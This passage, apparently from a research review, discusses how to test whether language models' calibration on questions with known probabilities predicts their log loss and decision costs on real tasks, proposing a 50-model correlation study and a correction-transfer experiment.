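The study also lacks known probabilities. Each game had one outcome, and all the questions came from 11 games, so luck in a few games could have affected many scores. Lee and colleagues suggest continuing each game many times from the same turn and using the share of continuations in which an event happens as an estimate of its probability. With 400 continuations, the margin of error would be at most 0.05, so the estimate would be close to the true probability even though a game is much more complicated than a bag of marbles.

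No published study appears to compare models' errors against known probabilities with the same models' log loss or decision losses on real tasks. Sharma and colleagues suggest adding human-written texts with human labels to their benchmark so that testers could compare generated and real cases directly, but have not yet added them.

### A study that would test the connection

Such a study would need about 50 models, including decision models and language models, with the same readout for each model throughout. Every model would answer constructed questions from families that no developer has seen, some with all the probabilities stated and some with the rule withheld. The main measure on these questions would be the mean KL divergence from the true probabilities. The belief loss that Sun and colleagues calculate could be a second measure, since it counts only errors that change a decision.

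The real tasks should have outcomes that were still uncertain when the models were released but are now known, such as loan repayments, election results or the next year's survey answers. Deußer and colleagues published the responses of Jev and two open models on 37 datasets. These could provide a comparison with tasks whose answers are mostly settled, but three models are too few to establish a correlation.

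Nobody knows the true probabilities on the real tasks, but the study could compare models without them. Randomness in the outcomes adds the same amount to the expected log loss of every model that answers the same questions, so the difference in log loss between two models estimates the difference in their KL divergence from the true probabilities. The lowest achievable decision cost is also the same for every model, so the difference in cost between two models estimates the difference in how far they exceed that minimum.

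The researchers would then calculate the correlation between models' scores on constructed and real questions, controlling for general capability. If the true remaining correlation were 0.4, a study of 50 models would detect it about four times in five. A measured correlation of zero would rule out values above about 0.3, which would count strongly against using scores on constructed questions to choose between equally capable models. Models from the same company often share training methods, so the effective sample size would be smaller than 50.

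A second experiment would test whether models make the same errors on constructed and real questions. Researchers would fit a correction to each model's answers on constructed questions, then apply it unchanged to the real tasks. If log loss fell, the constructed questions would have measured a fault that also affects real answers, but if it rose for most models, the correction would have been specific to the constructed questions.

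How far Jev's results carry over probably depends on the kind of real task. The high temperature that would correct its overconfidence on the four-label questions without a clue would make its probabilities worse where the text settles the answer. Nobody has tested whether that temperature would help with outcomes that are still open, such as loan defaults.
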